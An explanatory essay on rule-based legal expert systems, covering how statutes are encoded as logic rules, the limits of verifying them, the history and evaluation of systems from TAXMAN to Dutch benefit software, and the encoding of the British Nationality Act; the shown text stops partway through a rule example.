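# What rule-based legal AI achieved, and why it did not deliver verifiability

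## What is a rule-based legal system, and what would it mean to verify one?

A rule-based legal system is a computer program that applies law to individual cases using explicit if-then rules, which people have written in advance from a statute or regulation. An official, a lawyer or a member of the public enters the facts of a case, and the program works out a legal conclusion, such as how much tax a person owes or whether they qualify for a benefit. Susskind, in *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*, called these programs diagnostic systems because they question the user and draw conclusions from the answers, much as a medical program goes from symptoms to a diagnosis. People can read the rules, which is much of the reason these systems appeal to anyone who has to check official decisions. How much they can establish by reading the rules depends on what they need to check.

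### One benefit, one claimant

A hypothetical one-sentence law entitles a person to a benefit if they are resident and earn under 200 a week, unless they are a full-time student. A version written for a computer might have three rules.

```
Rule 1   X is entitled
           if X is resident
           and X earns under 200 a week
           and not [the student exception applies to X]

Rule 2   the student exception applies to X
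           if X is a full-time student

Rule 3   X earns under 200 a week
           if X has weekly earnings of E
           and E is less than 200
```

The variables X and E stand for any person and any amount. Writing a legal text as rules a computer can run is called encoding, and so is the result. The three rules together form the rule base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them to a case, and it can also run rules on other subjects. *FÆRDXEL* (Cruz-Filipe and Vistrup, 2024) describes a system for Danish traffic law with the same two parts. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), which encoded much of a citizenship statute, traced the advantages people claimed for such systems mainly to this separation. Those advantages were that the rules stay easy to understand and change, and that the system can display the grounds for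 its conclusions.

Rules 2 and 3 are Horn clauses. A Horn clause of this kind has exactly one conclusion and any number of conditions, all positive and joined by "and". A clause with no conditions is a fact, so the details of a claimant go into the system in the same form as the law. Suppose the file on a claimant named Anna holds two facts and nothing about her studies.

```
Anna is resident
Anna has weekly earnings of 150
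```

To decide whether Anna is entitled, an engine that reasons backwards starts from that question and works down to the conditions. It searches for a rule whose conclusion matches, finds Rule 1, and puts Anna in place of X, which leaves three conditions to establish. Her residence is a stored fact. For her earnings, the engine goes to Rule 3, finds the figure of 150 and computes that it is less than 200. The remaining condition has "not" in front, so the engine tries to prove that the student exception does apply. Rule 2 reduces this to whether Anna is a full-time student. Nothing in the system establishes that she is, so the attempt fails. The engine treats this failure as satisfying the "not" condition and concludes that Anna is entitled. The record of which rules and facts led to the conclusion is called the trace.

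```
Anna is entitled                               Rule 1
  Anna is resident                             fact in file
  Anna earns under 200 a week                  Rule 3
    Anna has weekly earnings of 150            fact in file
    150 is less than 200                       computed
  not [the student exception applies to Anna]  no proof found
```

Working systems print this in ordinary sentences. FÆRDXEL has a template for every predicate, such as "P is a road user". With *XAI-LAW* (2026), a tool for modelling judicial decisions, people annotate the rules with phrases, which the program assembles into a tree of reasons why a defendant is guilty of causing injury. A small drawback is that the reader sees the label somebody attached to a rule, so a wrong label would produce a fluent account of a different rule.

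Residence, the earnings figure and student status are input conditions, which no rule derives and somebody has to supply. In the citizenship program, an answer could come from stored data or from the user, who could type "why" to see which rule needed it. Some input conditions are harder to answer than others. A payslip more or less settles a weekly wage, but "of good character", which the citizenship program also left to its users, requires a legal judgement even though the user answers only yes or no. A review of that program by the research project COHUBICOL, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, notes that only courts and tribunals can settle such meanings with authority, so a result that rests on the user's own interpretation may not match theirs. "Resident" presents some of the same difficulty because ordinary words have open texture, meaning that unforeseen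 cases can always arise in which it is undecided whether the word applies.

### What "unless" does to a program

Because of its "not", Rule 1 goes slightly beyond a Horn clause. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) gives the general form:

h ← b₁, …, bₖ, not bₖ₊₁, …, not bₙ

Here h is the conclusion. The rule applies when the first k conditions can be proved and the remaining ones cannot. Rule 1 has two positive conditions and one negative condition.

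This reading of "not" is called negation as failure. The engine treats a statement as false because every attempt to prove it has failed, which is sensible when the file is complete. The engine's inference is right if the claim form included a question about study and Anna answered no. But if the form never included the question, the engine would still reach the same conclusion, and the trace above would look identical. Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, called this the obvious problem with the method. People write down only when something holds, and negation as failure adds that it holds in no other case, whether or not they meant that.

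An encoder could instead require proof that Anna is not a student. Her file doesn't say whether she is, so she would be refused. The same sentence of law and the same two facts therefore give opposite results, depending on who has to prove what. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) reports this confusion in rules that an AI agent wrote from the EU's data protection regulation. The law has exceptions that count only if someone establishes them, but the agent wrote them as eight negative conditions, each needing its own fact. This shifted the burden of proof to the wrong side. The legal outcome was still correct because the facts supplied happened to cover every condition. A right answer in one case is therefore rather weak evidence that the rules behind it are right.

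The entitlement rule is also defeasible, meaning that it holds unless an exception defeats it. If a university letter arrives tomorrow showing that Anna studies full time, we have to withdraw the conclusion. Classical logic does not allow this, because adding a premise can never overturn an established conclusion (Grimmelmann 2022, *Programming Languages and Law*). This is one reason researchers have built programming languages for law with exceptions as a basic feature. Exceptions can also have their own exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the pattern as A holds unless B applies, unless C overrides B. Our law would follow this pattern if it excluded full-time students but made an exception for those with children.

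Kowalski considered an exception stated in a separate sentence, such as "a full-time student is not entitled". If this were added as an independent rule, the engine could derive that a resident student on 150 a week both is and is not entitled. His remedy is to add an "and not" condition to every rule that has entitlement as its conclusion, which is how Rule 1 got its third condition. If an amendment creates a second route to the benefit and the programmer forgets the condition there, students will qualify by the new route, and checking Rule 1 will not reveal the mistake.

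Some rule languages handle this differently. *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (2026) describes one, ErgoAI, in which a tag on a rule makes it defeasible and a separately chosen "argumentation theory" determines how defeasible reasoning works. Different modules can use different theories. Someone who reads only the rules in such a system therefore misses part of what determines the result.

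### Four checks

For a decision to be correct for the right reasons, four conditions must hold. The toy system can fail any one of them while meeting the other three.

1. Whether the encoders read the law correctly. "Earning" could mean pay before tax or after it. Ben makes 220 a week before tax and 185 after. If the encoders chose pay after tax and the law means pay before tax, Ben receives money he is not due.
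2. Whether the code matches that reading. The programmer types "E is at most 200" where the encoders meant "less than 200", and a claimant on exactly 200 wrongly qualifies.
3. Whether the engine runs the code correctly. Suppose a fault makes it compare amounts as text instead of as numbers. In alphabetical order "90" comes after "200", because 9 comes after 2, so a claimant on 90 a week is refused.
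4. Whether the facts fed in are right. An employer enters a monthly wage of 600 in the weekly field, and someone who earns about 140 a week loses the benefit.

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* repeats the computer scientist Barry Boehm's version, in which verification means asking "Am I building the product right?" and validation means asking "Am I building the right product?" The formal definitions are similar. The US Department of Energy follows an engineering standard under which verification includes objective evidence that software conforms to its requirements. NIST, the US standards institute, uses an international definition of validation as confirmation that the requirements for a specific intended use have been fulfilled.

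In a rule-based legal system, the specification is somebody's reading of the law. Verification shows that the program meets the specification, so it covers the code and the engine. Validation shows that the specification states the law correctly. Neither, in this sense, checks whether the wage figure in a particular claimant's file is correct.

Verification can be stronger than testing because a proof can cover every possible input. Trying the toy system on claimants earning 150 and 250 would not expose the slip at exactly 200, and Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) stress in *Accountable Algorithms* that such testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. But one could prove from Rules 1 and 2 that the system never finds a person entitled if it has them on file as a full-time student, whatever their earnings.

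Nothing comparable exists for validation. Sergot and colleagues compared an encoded statute to the axioms of a mathematical theory. Mathematicians can derive theorems rigorously, they wrote, but there is "no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". Kroll and colleagues note that laws are often imprecise on purpose, so people can always dispute whether a property proved of the software is the one the policy required. Even plain provisions need interpretive decisions. For the Danish section requiring road users to obey traffic signs, Cruz-Filipe and Vistrup added a condition that the driver and the sign be on the same road, which they took from a standard reference work on traffic law.

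One can sometimes compare a reading of the law with what happened in practice. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) encoded the Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium enterprises and compared the results with the status that listed companies had disclosed in their annual reports. The two agreed in 89.1% of 10,901 firm-years (one firm in one year). One sentence in a transitional provision allowed two readings, which gave different results in 189 firm-years. The disclosures matched the reading Bae had chosen in 130 of these and the other reading in 59. A programmer could encode either reading without error, so verifying the code could not establish which was right. The disclosures cannot establish this either, because they record how companies described themselves, and no court ruling on the point was found. They are still better evidence than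 the usual test, which compares a program's answers with those of someone who read the same law, so that the program can score well by sharing that person's reading.

Bae also examined a sample of 60 of the 1,183 disagreements. About 32% appeared to stem from requirements on a firm's independence that the program left out, and 27% from a grace period that the firm had used before the data began. Bae judged that missing facts explained most of the gap better than misread law did. This judgement is tentative because Bae classified the cases without ownership records, but it suggests that the facts need checking as much as the rules do.

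### What a reader of the rules can establish

Transparency, meaning that people can see the rules, is different from verification and validation. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that a process is fair. It is not always necessary because cryptographic methods can prove that an authority applied its announced rules consistently while parts of the process stay secret. As evidence that disclosure is not sufficient, they cite Heartbleed, a serious security flaw that remained for two years in software whose code anyone could read. That example is less relevant to three short rules in near-English than to a large ordinary program. They also argue that a person can still wonder whether a published rule decided her case, however clear the rule is, and this argument applies to rules of any length.

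A trace is meant to answer that, and it does if one can trust it. Kroll and colleagues point out that someone can rewrite a log, like any other file, to show events that never took place. Even an unaltered trace may not reveal a mistake. Ben's would list weekly earnings of 185, then the computation that 185 is less than 200, then his entitlement. Every line follows from the one before, but the decision is wrong. The trace is more useful to the claimant whose employer entered 600, because it shows the false figure to the one person likely to recognise it.

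Readable rules make it easier to check that the code matches the encoders' reading of the law. A benefits lawyer who knows what the encoders intended can compare Rule 3 with the words "under 200 a week" and spot "at most" without running anything. Readable rules don't help with checking the engine, because the fault that sorts 90 after 200 isn't in the rule base. A reader can learn from the rules which facts matter, and from the trace which facts the system used, but has to check whether those facts are true against payslips and registers. The reading of the law is the hard case. If the encoders write "earnings after tax", readers can see the choice and challenge it. But if the encoders write only "earnings", as in Rule 3, the choice is hidden in whatever figure is entered. Even when the choice is visible, challenging it requires someone who knows that the law could mean something else, and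 some way of deciding which reading is right.

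## What did the builders promise, and what did the systems achieve?

The work began as an attempt to write clearer law. In 1957 the American legal scholar Layman Allen proposed in the *Yale Law Journal* that lawyers should use symbolic logic to draft and interpret documents, which they could do without a computer. He was interested in the ambiguity that comes from a sentence's structure, which can arise even when every word is precise. For example, a hypothetical law might give a bus pass to anyone who is "resident and over 60 or disabled". The residence requirement could apply to everyone or only to people over 60, so a disabled visitor would get a pass on one reading but not the other. Anyone who writes this sentence in logic has to decide where to put the brackets, and so has to notice the ambiguity.

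Twenty years later Thorne McCarty described TAXMAN, a program for US corporate tax. A user described a company reorganisation in terms of shares and transfers, and TAXMAN worked out whether it met the tax code's definitions of a tax-free reorganisation. The courts had added looser requirements, such as a genuine business purpose, and McCarty saw these as the harder problem. Meanwhile, Ronald Stamper's group at the London School of Economics was developing LEGOL, a formal language for stating the rules in legislation. *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice* (Timmer and Rietveld, 2019) traces the use of such systems in legal practice to a 1979 article by James Sprowl about a computer that drafted documents from statutes and regulations.

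Around 1980, Donald Waterman and Mark Peterson at the RAND Corporation in California built a rule-based model of how lawyers and insurers settle injury claims over defective products. Its rules covered legal doctrine and the working judgement of people who settle claims for a living, such as what a given claim is worth. Including that judgement makes the model harder to check than TAXMAN, whose definitions a reader can compare with the tax code, because no official text sets out how a claims adjuster values an injury.

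In the 1980s people called both kinds of program expert systems. The best-known model was MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford that recommended antibiotics. Philip Leith, a law lecturer and early critic of the legal versions, quotes a 1984 description of the enterprise in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010). It was "a form of intellectual cloning", which would make expertise "easily replicated, readily distributed, and essentially immortal". For law, the promise was cheap, good advice for people who could not afford a lawyer. Leith recalls funders who thought this could be achieved simply by translating legislation into a formalism, or by taking some experts away for a few days and having them lay out the rules.

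The group around Robert Kowalski at Imperial College London chose legislation and worked in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Their citizenship program became the standard example in Britain, although COHUBICOL classes it as a proof of concept. In April 1986 the group moved on to a much larger project on the law of supplementary benefit, then the UK's main means-tested welfare payment. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, describes that project. Marek Sergot, a member of the group, had written in 1982 that once the law is in a suitable form of logic, "that formulation can function as a program which interprets the law", a claim for which Leith later criticized him.

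Sergot and colleagues gave three advantages for this form: the rules are easy to understand, they are easy to modify, and the system can explain its conclusions. All three concern what people can do with the program, so testing them would require watching lawyers read the rules, programmers amend them and claimants use the explanations. Almost all the evidence from this period instead concerns whether the decisions were correct and whether anyone used the system.

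The Latent Damage System (1988) combined the two approaches. Phillip Capper, a respected academic lawyer who had also been a programmer, worked with Richard Susskind to encode his understanding of when people lose the right to sue over damage that stays hidden for years. The legislation ran to six dense pages. The system was one of the few from that decade that outsiders could obtain, and Capper and Susskind aimed it at lawyers. According to Leith, the early idea of selling legal advice programs directly to the public had faded quickly, partly because of worries about liability. Susskind's own claims were fairly restrained. According to Ennals in *Book Reviews*, he held that legal philosophy poses no theoretical obstacle to rule-based systems of limited scope.

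### Systems that went into use

The best evidence that such systems could work comes from the Netherlands. Marga Groothuis, a legal scholar at Leiden University, studied two government systems there. She checked decisions they had produced or helped to produce against the relevant statute and the general rules of administrative law. *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands* (Groothuis, 2006) summarises both studies.

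One of the systems, IHS, handled housing benefit for the Ministry of Planning. It processed three quarters of applications with no human involvement. It also wrote every decision letter, and nobody read the letters before they went into envelopes. Between July 1997 and July 1998 the ministry made 1,031,000 decisions on first applications. Groothuis drew 200 of these at random and used the file on each to check it against a list of legal requirements. She found no errors in the content of any of them.

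A sample of 200 with no errors is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, or some 15,000 households that year. Even so, few offices full of clerks could have matched the result. Groothuis attributes it to the kind of law involved. The rules for calculating the benefit were complicated, but they left no room for judgement, so programmers could turn them into a fixed series of steps.

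IHS calculated every amount in the sample correctly, but in 16 of the 200 cases (8%) the letter failed to give proper grounds for the decision, which Dutch law requires. IHS assembled its letters from standard blocks of text, and a few of the blocks left out steps in the reasoning, which made the grounds incomprehensible. Computing an answer by explicit rules evidently does not guarantee an explanation that a claimant can follow, even though explanation was one of the three advantages.

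The other system, MR-ABW, supported municipal officials who decided on social assistance, the benefit of last resort. About a fifth of Dutch municipalities used it. It put questions to the official, showed an intermediate conclusion after each answer, and then drafted a report and a decision. Groothuis checked 30 of the 1,145 decisions on first applications that one municipality made in 1999, and found 25 errors. She sorted the errors in both studies by how much the system helped with the task in which each error occurred.

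| System | Help with the task | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHS, 200 decisions | Full | 0 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| | Incomplete | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MR-ABW, 30 decisions | Full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Incomplete | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| | None | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The only error in a task that MR-ABW fully supported concerned a rule that let parents of children under five keep part of their earnings without losing benefit. The applicant qualified, but the official had probably answered one of the questions wrongly. Officials did worse on tasks that the system only partly supported. For penalties, for example, it supplied a draft text imposing the sanction but did not help officials weigh the claimant's circumstances, which the Act also required them to do. The officials used the draft without weighing those circumstances.

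Groothuis concludes that such systems can improve decisions, especially those involving complex calculations, and that errors occur where support is limited. The figures are consistent with this but don't establish it. They omit how many tasks fell into each category, so error rates can't be calculated, and neither study had a comparison group of officials working without the software. The nearest thing to a baseline is in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, where Bench-Capon cites experiments by Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson suggesting that more than 20% of decisions under the Dutch social assistance act were typically wrong. Eight content errors in 30 decisions is not obviously better than that, although the sample is tiny and the two figures may count errors differently. The evidence for fully automating precise rules is much stronger than the evidence for helping an official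 apply a law that needs judgement.

Bench-Capon also describes a system that forecast retirement pensions for the UK's social security department in the 1980s. He writes that it greatly reduced the error rate, citing a 1988 conference paper, but he gives no figures. Human officials did make many errors in benefit decisions. A parliamentary committee reported in 2004 that half of the decisions on Disability Living Allowance were wrong. But eligibility for that benefit depended on how much care a person needed, which is much harder to write as rules than a pension calculation.

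Australia probably built the largest systems. Alastair Morrison, who had written a thesis on AI and law and come away rather disillusioned, reviewed the field in *W(h)ither AI and Law* (2004), an article for the UK's Society for Computers and Law (SCL). His main example of success was the company SoftLaw, which had built systems of tens of thousands of rules for the Australian government and whose work included veterans' compensation claims. He also mentions GetAid, which assessed eligibility for legal aid in the state of Victoria, and a web service in Idaho that helped people without lawyers apply for protection orders. Governments and legal aid bodies evidently found the technique worth paying for. But the number of rules in a system doesn't show whether they were right, and according to the SCL article, the field had no accepted way to find out. Susskind had called for a method of evaluating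 legal expert systems in 1987, and researchers were still presenting early work on one at the field's main conference in 2003.

Tax is the most familiar case. Tens of millions of Americans prepare their returns with commercial software that asks questions and applies the tax rules to the answers, and the French tax authority uses its own program to compute the whole country's income tax. Public benefit calculators similarly tell people what they could claim. Many of these programs are ordinary software, with no separate rule base that a lawyer could read. Their success is therefore good evidence that computers can apply precise law to huge numbers of people, but weaker evidence for the Imperial group's claim that keeping the rules readable and separate from the engine helps.

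Encoding also exposed faults in the law, as Allen would have expected. Bae, for example, had to choose between two readings of the ambiguous Korean transitional provision before the program could run. The Imperial group tried to use this effect before a law took force. *Support for Policy Makers* (Bench-Capon, 1987) describes work on logical models that would help officials formulate legislation, as one strand of the project with the social security department. Anyone who encodes a statute carefully gets this benefit, even if the program never handles a case. Later readers do not, because the finished rules show them only the interpretation the encoders chose.

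### Why municipalities turned down Tessec

In the 1980s, researchers developed and tested a predecessor to MR-ABW called Tessec, an expert system for the same social assistance act. Svensson (2002) reports that several studies showed it could improve administrative decisions. Municipalities did not adopt it, however, and its development stopped. By about 2000, the MR family of commercial products, which included MR-ABW, was doing the same job. Svensson considers these systems very similar to Tessec, except that offices all over the country were using them.

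If the systems were so alike, the technology can't explain the difference. Svensson attributes it to a shift in attitudes to the role of legislation during the 1990s. In a separate chapter, *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making*, Svensson (2002) names the role of national regulation, the professional status of the officials and the closer scrutiny of their offices. These factors could work together. An official who thinks of the Act as background to a professional judgement about a family has little use for a program that applies it to the letter, but the program becomes attractive once auditors start asking whether each decision follows the Act.

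Mycin met much the same resistance in medicine. Hospital doctors did not use it on the wards, and its creator, Edward Shortliffe, found that this was largely because experts decide for themselves how to do their work. Lawyers had not changed much in this respect when Timmer and Rietveld asked about them in 2018. Unless a system saved them time, they tended to work around it, for example by continuing to draft contracts in a word processor.

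The case of Tessec suggests that use is a poor measure of a program's quality, though much of the argument about the field's success relies on it. Dutch offices rejected Tessec despite its good evaluations, then bought very similar systems in which Groothuis found many errors. Adoption seems to depend heavily on what an office wants, and only loosely on how well a program performs in a trial.

The Dutch systems are still running. The Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms in government use, has an entry last changed in September 2025 for a system that about 80 municipalities use to process social assistance. The system has been in service since 2007, and staff can depart from its result. The entry's field for an impact assessment is blank. Another entry, for assistance software from the supplier Centric, describes the software's output as "a legally correct and complete decision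 and report". Given what Groothuis found in 1999, that description needs supporting evidence.

### Money, law schools and a quarrel about logic

In Britain the boom owed a lot to the Alvey Programme, which funded government-backed research in information technology in the 1980s. Leith puts its cost at £200 million of public money, with almost as much again from industry. Legal systems were a small part of the programme, but the money was still a fortune to researchers in law and computing. A critical report by James Lighthill had led to deep cuts in funding for artificial intelligence in the 1970s, and few people wanted to put the new money at risk. Leith also thinks that Alvey deprived better ideas of funding, such as legal search engines and citation systems.

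Leith's other explanation is about how British lawyers thought. Most law teachers, he writes, had grown up with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's picture of law as a system of rules whose meaning is settled in most cases, apart from a "penumbra of doubt". On that view, programming the law looks like a clerical job. But in his own research with practising barristers, Leith found that they valued knowing procedure above knowing the substance of the law, worried constantly about whether the facts would stand up, and thought that the result of almost every case depended on the judge. He sees law as a contest, and asks the reader to imagine two litigants in court, each waving an expert system's printout in their own favour.

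This is a good argument against a machine that replaces barristers, but a much weaker one against a machine that calculates housing benefit, since hardly any of the million Dutch decisions in 1997–98 would have reached a judge. Barristers are bound to find law contentious because they see the disputes that people could not settle any other way.

The public quarrel began in 1986, when the *Computer Journal* published Leith's paper *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. The paper grew out of his doctoral thesis, which had dismissed logic programming in a page or two until his examiners, one of whom was keen on Prolog, told him to deal with it more fully. The journal distanced itself from the paper, and the argument spread to *The Guardian*, where Kowalski published a reply in April 1987. Leith concedes that his tone could have been more measured. Stamper, of LEGOL, had been one of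 the examiners, and by 1991 he too was warning lawyers in print about expert systems.

Part of Leith's complaint was a technical one, that the Imperial group misunderstood the "if" in their own rules, since philosophers of logic have long disputed whether the formal conditional matches the "if" of ordinary English. His 2010 restatement of this objection is confused. He says that the group used counterfactuals, and he defines a counterfactual as logical implication, but a counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in other circumstances, and Prolog rules aren't. One can fairly ask of each rule in the citizenship program whether it leads to its conclusion in the way the statute requires, without settling what "if" means in English.

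Leith's complaint that the logic programmers knew little law did more damage. Ennals, who had worked under Kowalski, thought that Leith misunderstood what they were trying to do but was right about this. He hoped that Susskind's book, written by someone with legal training, would end what he called a dialogue of the deaf. It didn't quite do so, and in 1994 Bench-Capon was still answering attacks from legal philosophy, this time from Bob Moles, who had been in the same circle of critics at Belfast as Leith. Bench-Capon (1994) defended a system with executable legislation at its core and case law and interpretive material around it. He called the approach practical and legitimate, but expressly did not claim that it was the best. His position was much more modest than Sergot's in 1982, and it gave interpretation a place in the design.

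Leith quotes a 2001 retrospective in which Kowalski wrote that "we failed to live up to some of our most ambitious promises", and reads this as an admission that the critics were right. But Kowalski was referring to promises about computing in general. He had hoped that logic programming would replace conventional programming languages, and he accepted that if it were as good as its supporters believed, it would have had the position that Java then held. The passage doesn't mention statutes, and logic programming could still be suitable for tasks such as calculating pensions even though it didn't replace conventional languages.

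Leith's explanations are also rather specific to Britain. Timmer and Rietveld describe the same boom and slump in the Netherlands, where neither Alvey nor the habits of British law schools can have caused it. Dutch universities set up research groups in the 1980s, when funding was easy to get and expectations were high. Then the systems proved expensive to maintain and worked well only with relatively simple rules, and many of the groups disappeared. Excessive ambition and poor attention to users' needs, which were common to both countries, probably explain more than the causes specific to Britain.

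### The retreat to "decision support"

Leith writes that by 2000 most people in the field had replaced the term "legal expert system" with "decision support". He presents this as a retreat, and for some it was. The builders of JURICAS, a set of programs from Erasmus University in Rotterdam, said that legal expert systems were not yet possible because too little was known empirically about how law works. In *Knowledge Systems and Law*, De Mulder, van Noortwijk and colleagues offered computerised advice systems instead. These would make sure that the user considered every relevant criterion, but the user would remain responsible.

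The dates don't entirely fit the story of a retreat, however. Bench-Capon's 1987 paper, written with Alvey funding at the height of the boom, already gives the project's aim as decision support for large organisations that work with legislation. And while academics said that a person would always decide, the Dutch housing ministry's IHS was issuing hundreds of thousands of decisions a year that no person had looked at.

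The change of name affects who is responsible for a mistake, because if the program only advises, the official is responsible for the decision. But the officials who used MR-ABW left out the same parts of the law as the program did, and Groothuis warned that users might rely on such a system too much and stop using their own knowledge. Those officials would then be responsible for decisions they had done little to check.

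### Was there any success at all?

Leith concludes that there was never any success. His evidence is strongest for the programs that inspired the legal ones. He cites a letter in which the makers of Prospector, a system for finding mineral deposits, disowned a widely repeated claim that it had earned a hundred million dollars. The team behind Dendral, a chemistry program, wrote that users did not always report back and took this as a sign of success. Leith suspects that people had stopped using it. In law, he points to CASE, a sentencing aid for magistrates that never got past the demonstration stage. Researchers often published descriptions of what a program would do before they had written it.

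This is a useful warning about the literature of the time, in which builders reported on their own work. But Leith also claims that anyone who examines a supposedly working legal expert system will find that nobody uses it, that its promoters oversold it, and that it is not much different from a checklist. Dutch and Australian systems contradict the claim about use. IHS had been making decisions in the Netherlands since around 1990, and SoftLaw's rule bases were running in Australia. In *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*, de Bruin, Prakken and colleagues (2002) described practical applications as increasingly common, at a time when, by Leith's account, the field had collapsed. Leith's article discusses none of these systems.

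Leith could reply that these systems are lists of boxes to tick. He says as much about the British health service's online questionnaires, which he calls simple decision trees, at best distant relatives of an expert system. If "expert" means doing what a good barrister does, then housing benefit software doesn't qualify, and Leith is right that nobody built what the enthusiasts had advertised. The disagreement is mostly about what to call success. The builders failed to reproduce a lawyer, but they kept their promise to apply a detailed statute to a very large number of people. Timmer and Rietveld report that Dutch agencies now redistribute more than €150 billion a year mainly through processes of this kind. The agencies use them where the facts are objective and available and the choices are binary, such as whether someone is over a certain age or income.

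In *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, Bench-Capon noted early on an apparent conflict between research and commerce. Researchers insisted that a legal system needed a deep model of its subject and a special logic of obligation and permission. Companies were meanwhile building systems with shallow models and very simple logic, which their builders claimed were successful in use. By 2003 research and commerce were much further apart. Morrison left that year's conference with the impression that the researchers, most of whom were no longer lawyers, had stopped trying to build systems of practical use. He thought the plain if-then rule was still the only AI technique with a proven record in law.

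One of Leith's verdicts has aged badly. In 2010 he listed natural language processing and the formal proof that programs are correct among the areas that Alvey had backed and that had come to nothing. Both are now central to attempts to turn law into code. He judged that a whole line of research had failed based on what it had produced by then.

Bench-Capon defends what he calls "good old fashioned AI and law" against newer programs that learn to predict decisions from past cases. His main example is a 2016 program that predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. The program explained its predictions only by listing its most heavily weighted words. One list began with "court", "applicant" and "article", which no court would accept as a reason. He also argues that past decisions are a poor guide when the law is changing, and that if officials decided many of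 them wrongly or with prejudice, the program will learn those mistakes. When the rules are explicit, people can examine each one and remove those that are biased.

He also claims that the older methods are more accurate, often reaching 90% or more. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the older systems he has in mind reasoned from small collections of precedents (186 cases in one instance) that people had already described in legally meaningful terms, while the learning program worked from the text of judgments. Producing such a description is a good part of the difficulty in a legal case. Language models have also changed the comparison since he wrote, because they can give reasons in ordinary legal prose, though those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

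The argument about examining rules holds up better, if someone can examine them. In the Netherlands, often nobody could. Timmer and Rietveld report the findings of two Dutch researchers who studied government systems in 2018. Marlies van Eck found that the rules behind automated decisions are often not available in a form that anyone could assess, which makes it hard for people to defend themselves against a decision. Mariette Lokin found that programmers at the tax authority and the immigration service often worked from models that were not based on a direct analysis of the legislation, and that the people who drafted the laws had little or no contact with the people who designed the systems.

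## How does a statute become a program?

Imperial College's citizenship program best shows how a statute is encoded, because Sergot and colleagues described the versions they discarded as well as the rules they kept. They chose the British Nationality Act 1981 partly because it was relatively self-contained and, in 1983, still too new to have any case law. The Act was also controversial because it created several new classes of citizenship, and they hoped that writing it in logic would clarify some of the disputed issues.

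A student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into rules in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. The group estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules, more than their computers could hold. By December 1983 they had a working version with about 150 rules on how people acquire British citizenship, which fitted on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. When the paper appeared in 1986, the group had still not moved the full set to a larger machine, so nobody had run all the rules together.

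The group wanted to find out whether Prolog's form of logic suited legislation, and never meant to build a working service. They tried the program on a limited number of real and hypothetical people. They stressed that they had not addressed "the broad and much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning". Much of Leith's criticism concerns that problem.

### The first rule

Section 1(1) of the *British Nationality Act 1981* (1981) covers people born in the UK after commencement, the day the Act took effect (1 January 1983). Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, their father or mother was a British citizen or was settled in the UK. The group's first attempt at the part about citizen parents looked roughly like this:

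```
X is a British citizen
   if X's birthplace is in the UK
   and X's date of birth is D
   and D is no earlier than commencement
   and P is a parent of X
   and P is a British citizen on D
```

A similar rule covers settled parents, and two small rules state that mothers and fathers are parents, which Parliament had no need to spell out. Section 50 defines "settled", so that term needs further rules.

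The group worked from the top down. They wrote the rules for citizenship first, and the program prompted the user about any lower-level condition they had not yet defined. This let them test the main rules early and postpone deciding how to handle "newborn infant" or "good character". They left "good character" as a condition attached to the answer.

In an example from the paper, a user asks whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, is a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program works back from Peter to his father, William, and prompts the user to say whether William was found abandoned as a baby, whether he was adopted, and whether he had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971 at the end of 1982. The last question is a legal one under a different statute, and the user answers it by typing "yes". The group expected an expert, or an encoding of the other Act, to answer such questions. If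 the answer is wrong, the program will still print a valid chain of reasoning from William to Peter.

### Later sections change earlier rules

The first rule proved inadequate when the group reached section 1(3), which gives some people born in the UK a right to register as citizens, but only if they are not already citizens under subsection (1) or (2). To apply it, the program has to record which subsection made somebody a citizen. It also has to keep track of dates, because the right depends on a parent becoming a citizen or settling while the child is a minor. The group therefore changed the rule's conclusion from "X is a British citizen" to "X acquires British citizenship on date D by section 1.1". They then needed another rule to determine whether someone who had acquired citizenship still held it on a later date, which requires that the person is alive and has not lost or renounced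 it in between.

Section 1(1) doesn't state when a person acquires citizenship. The group assumed that it happens at birth. That is surely the natural reading, but someone who reads only the finished rule could think the date comes from the Act.

Some later provisions were easy to add. Section 48, on children born after a parent's death, needed only a few extra rules. Others changed the meaning of words that the program already used. Under section 50(9), a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children, while a woman is the mother of all of hers. Section 47 allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry, so a man can become a child's father, for the purposes of the Act, some time after the birth. The group had to change "P is a parent of X" to "P is a parent of X on date D" and alter every rule that mentioned parents.

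Nothing in section 1(1) indicates this. A lawyer who compared the first rule with section 1(1) would have found that they matched well, even though the rule was wrong. The group hoped that the resemblance between rules and text would increase people's confidence in the program's accuracy. The resemblance does help a reader check a rule against its own section, but only a reader who knows the whole Act would catch an error that comes from a section fifty pages away.

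### The abandoned baby

Section 1(2) concerns a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK. "Unless the contrary is shown", the law treats the baby as born in the UK after the Act took effect, to a parent who was a citizen or settled. A foundling can't prove who her parents are, so the Act gives her the benefit of the doubt.

The group's version, again slightly reworded, was:

```
X acquires British citizenship on date D by section 1.2
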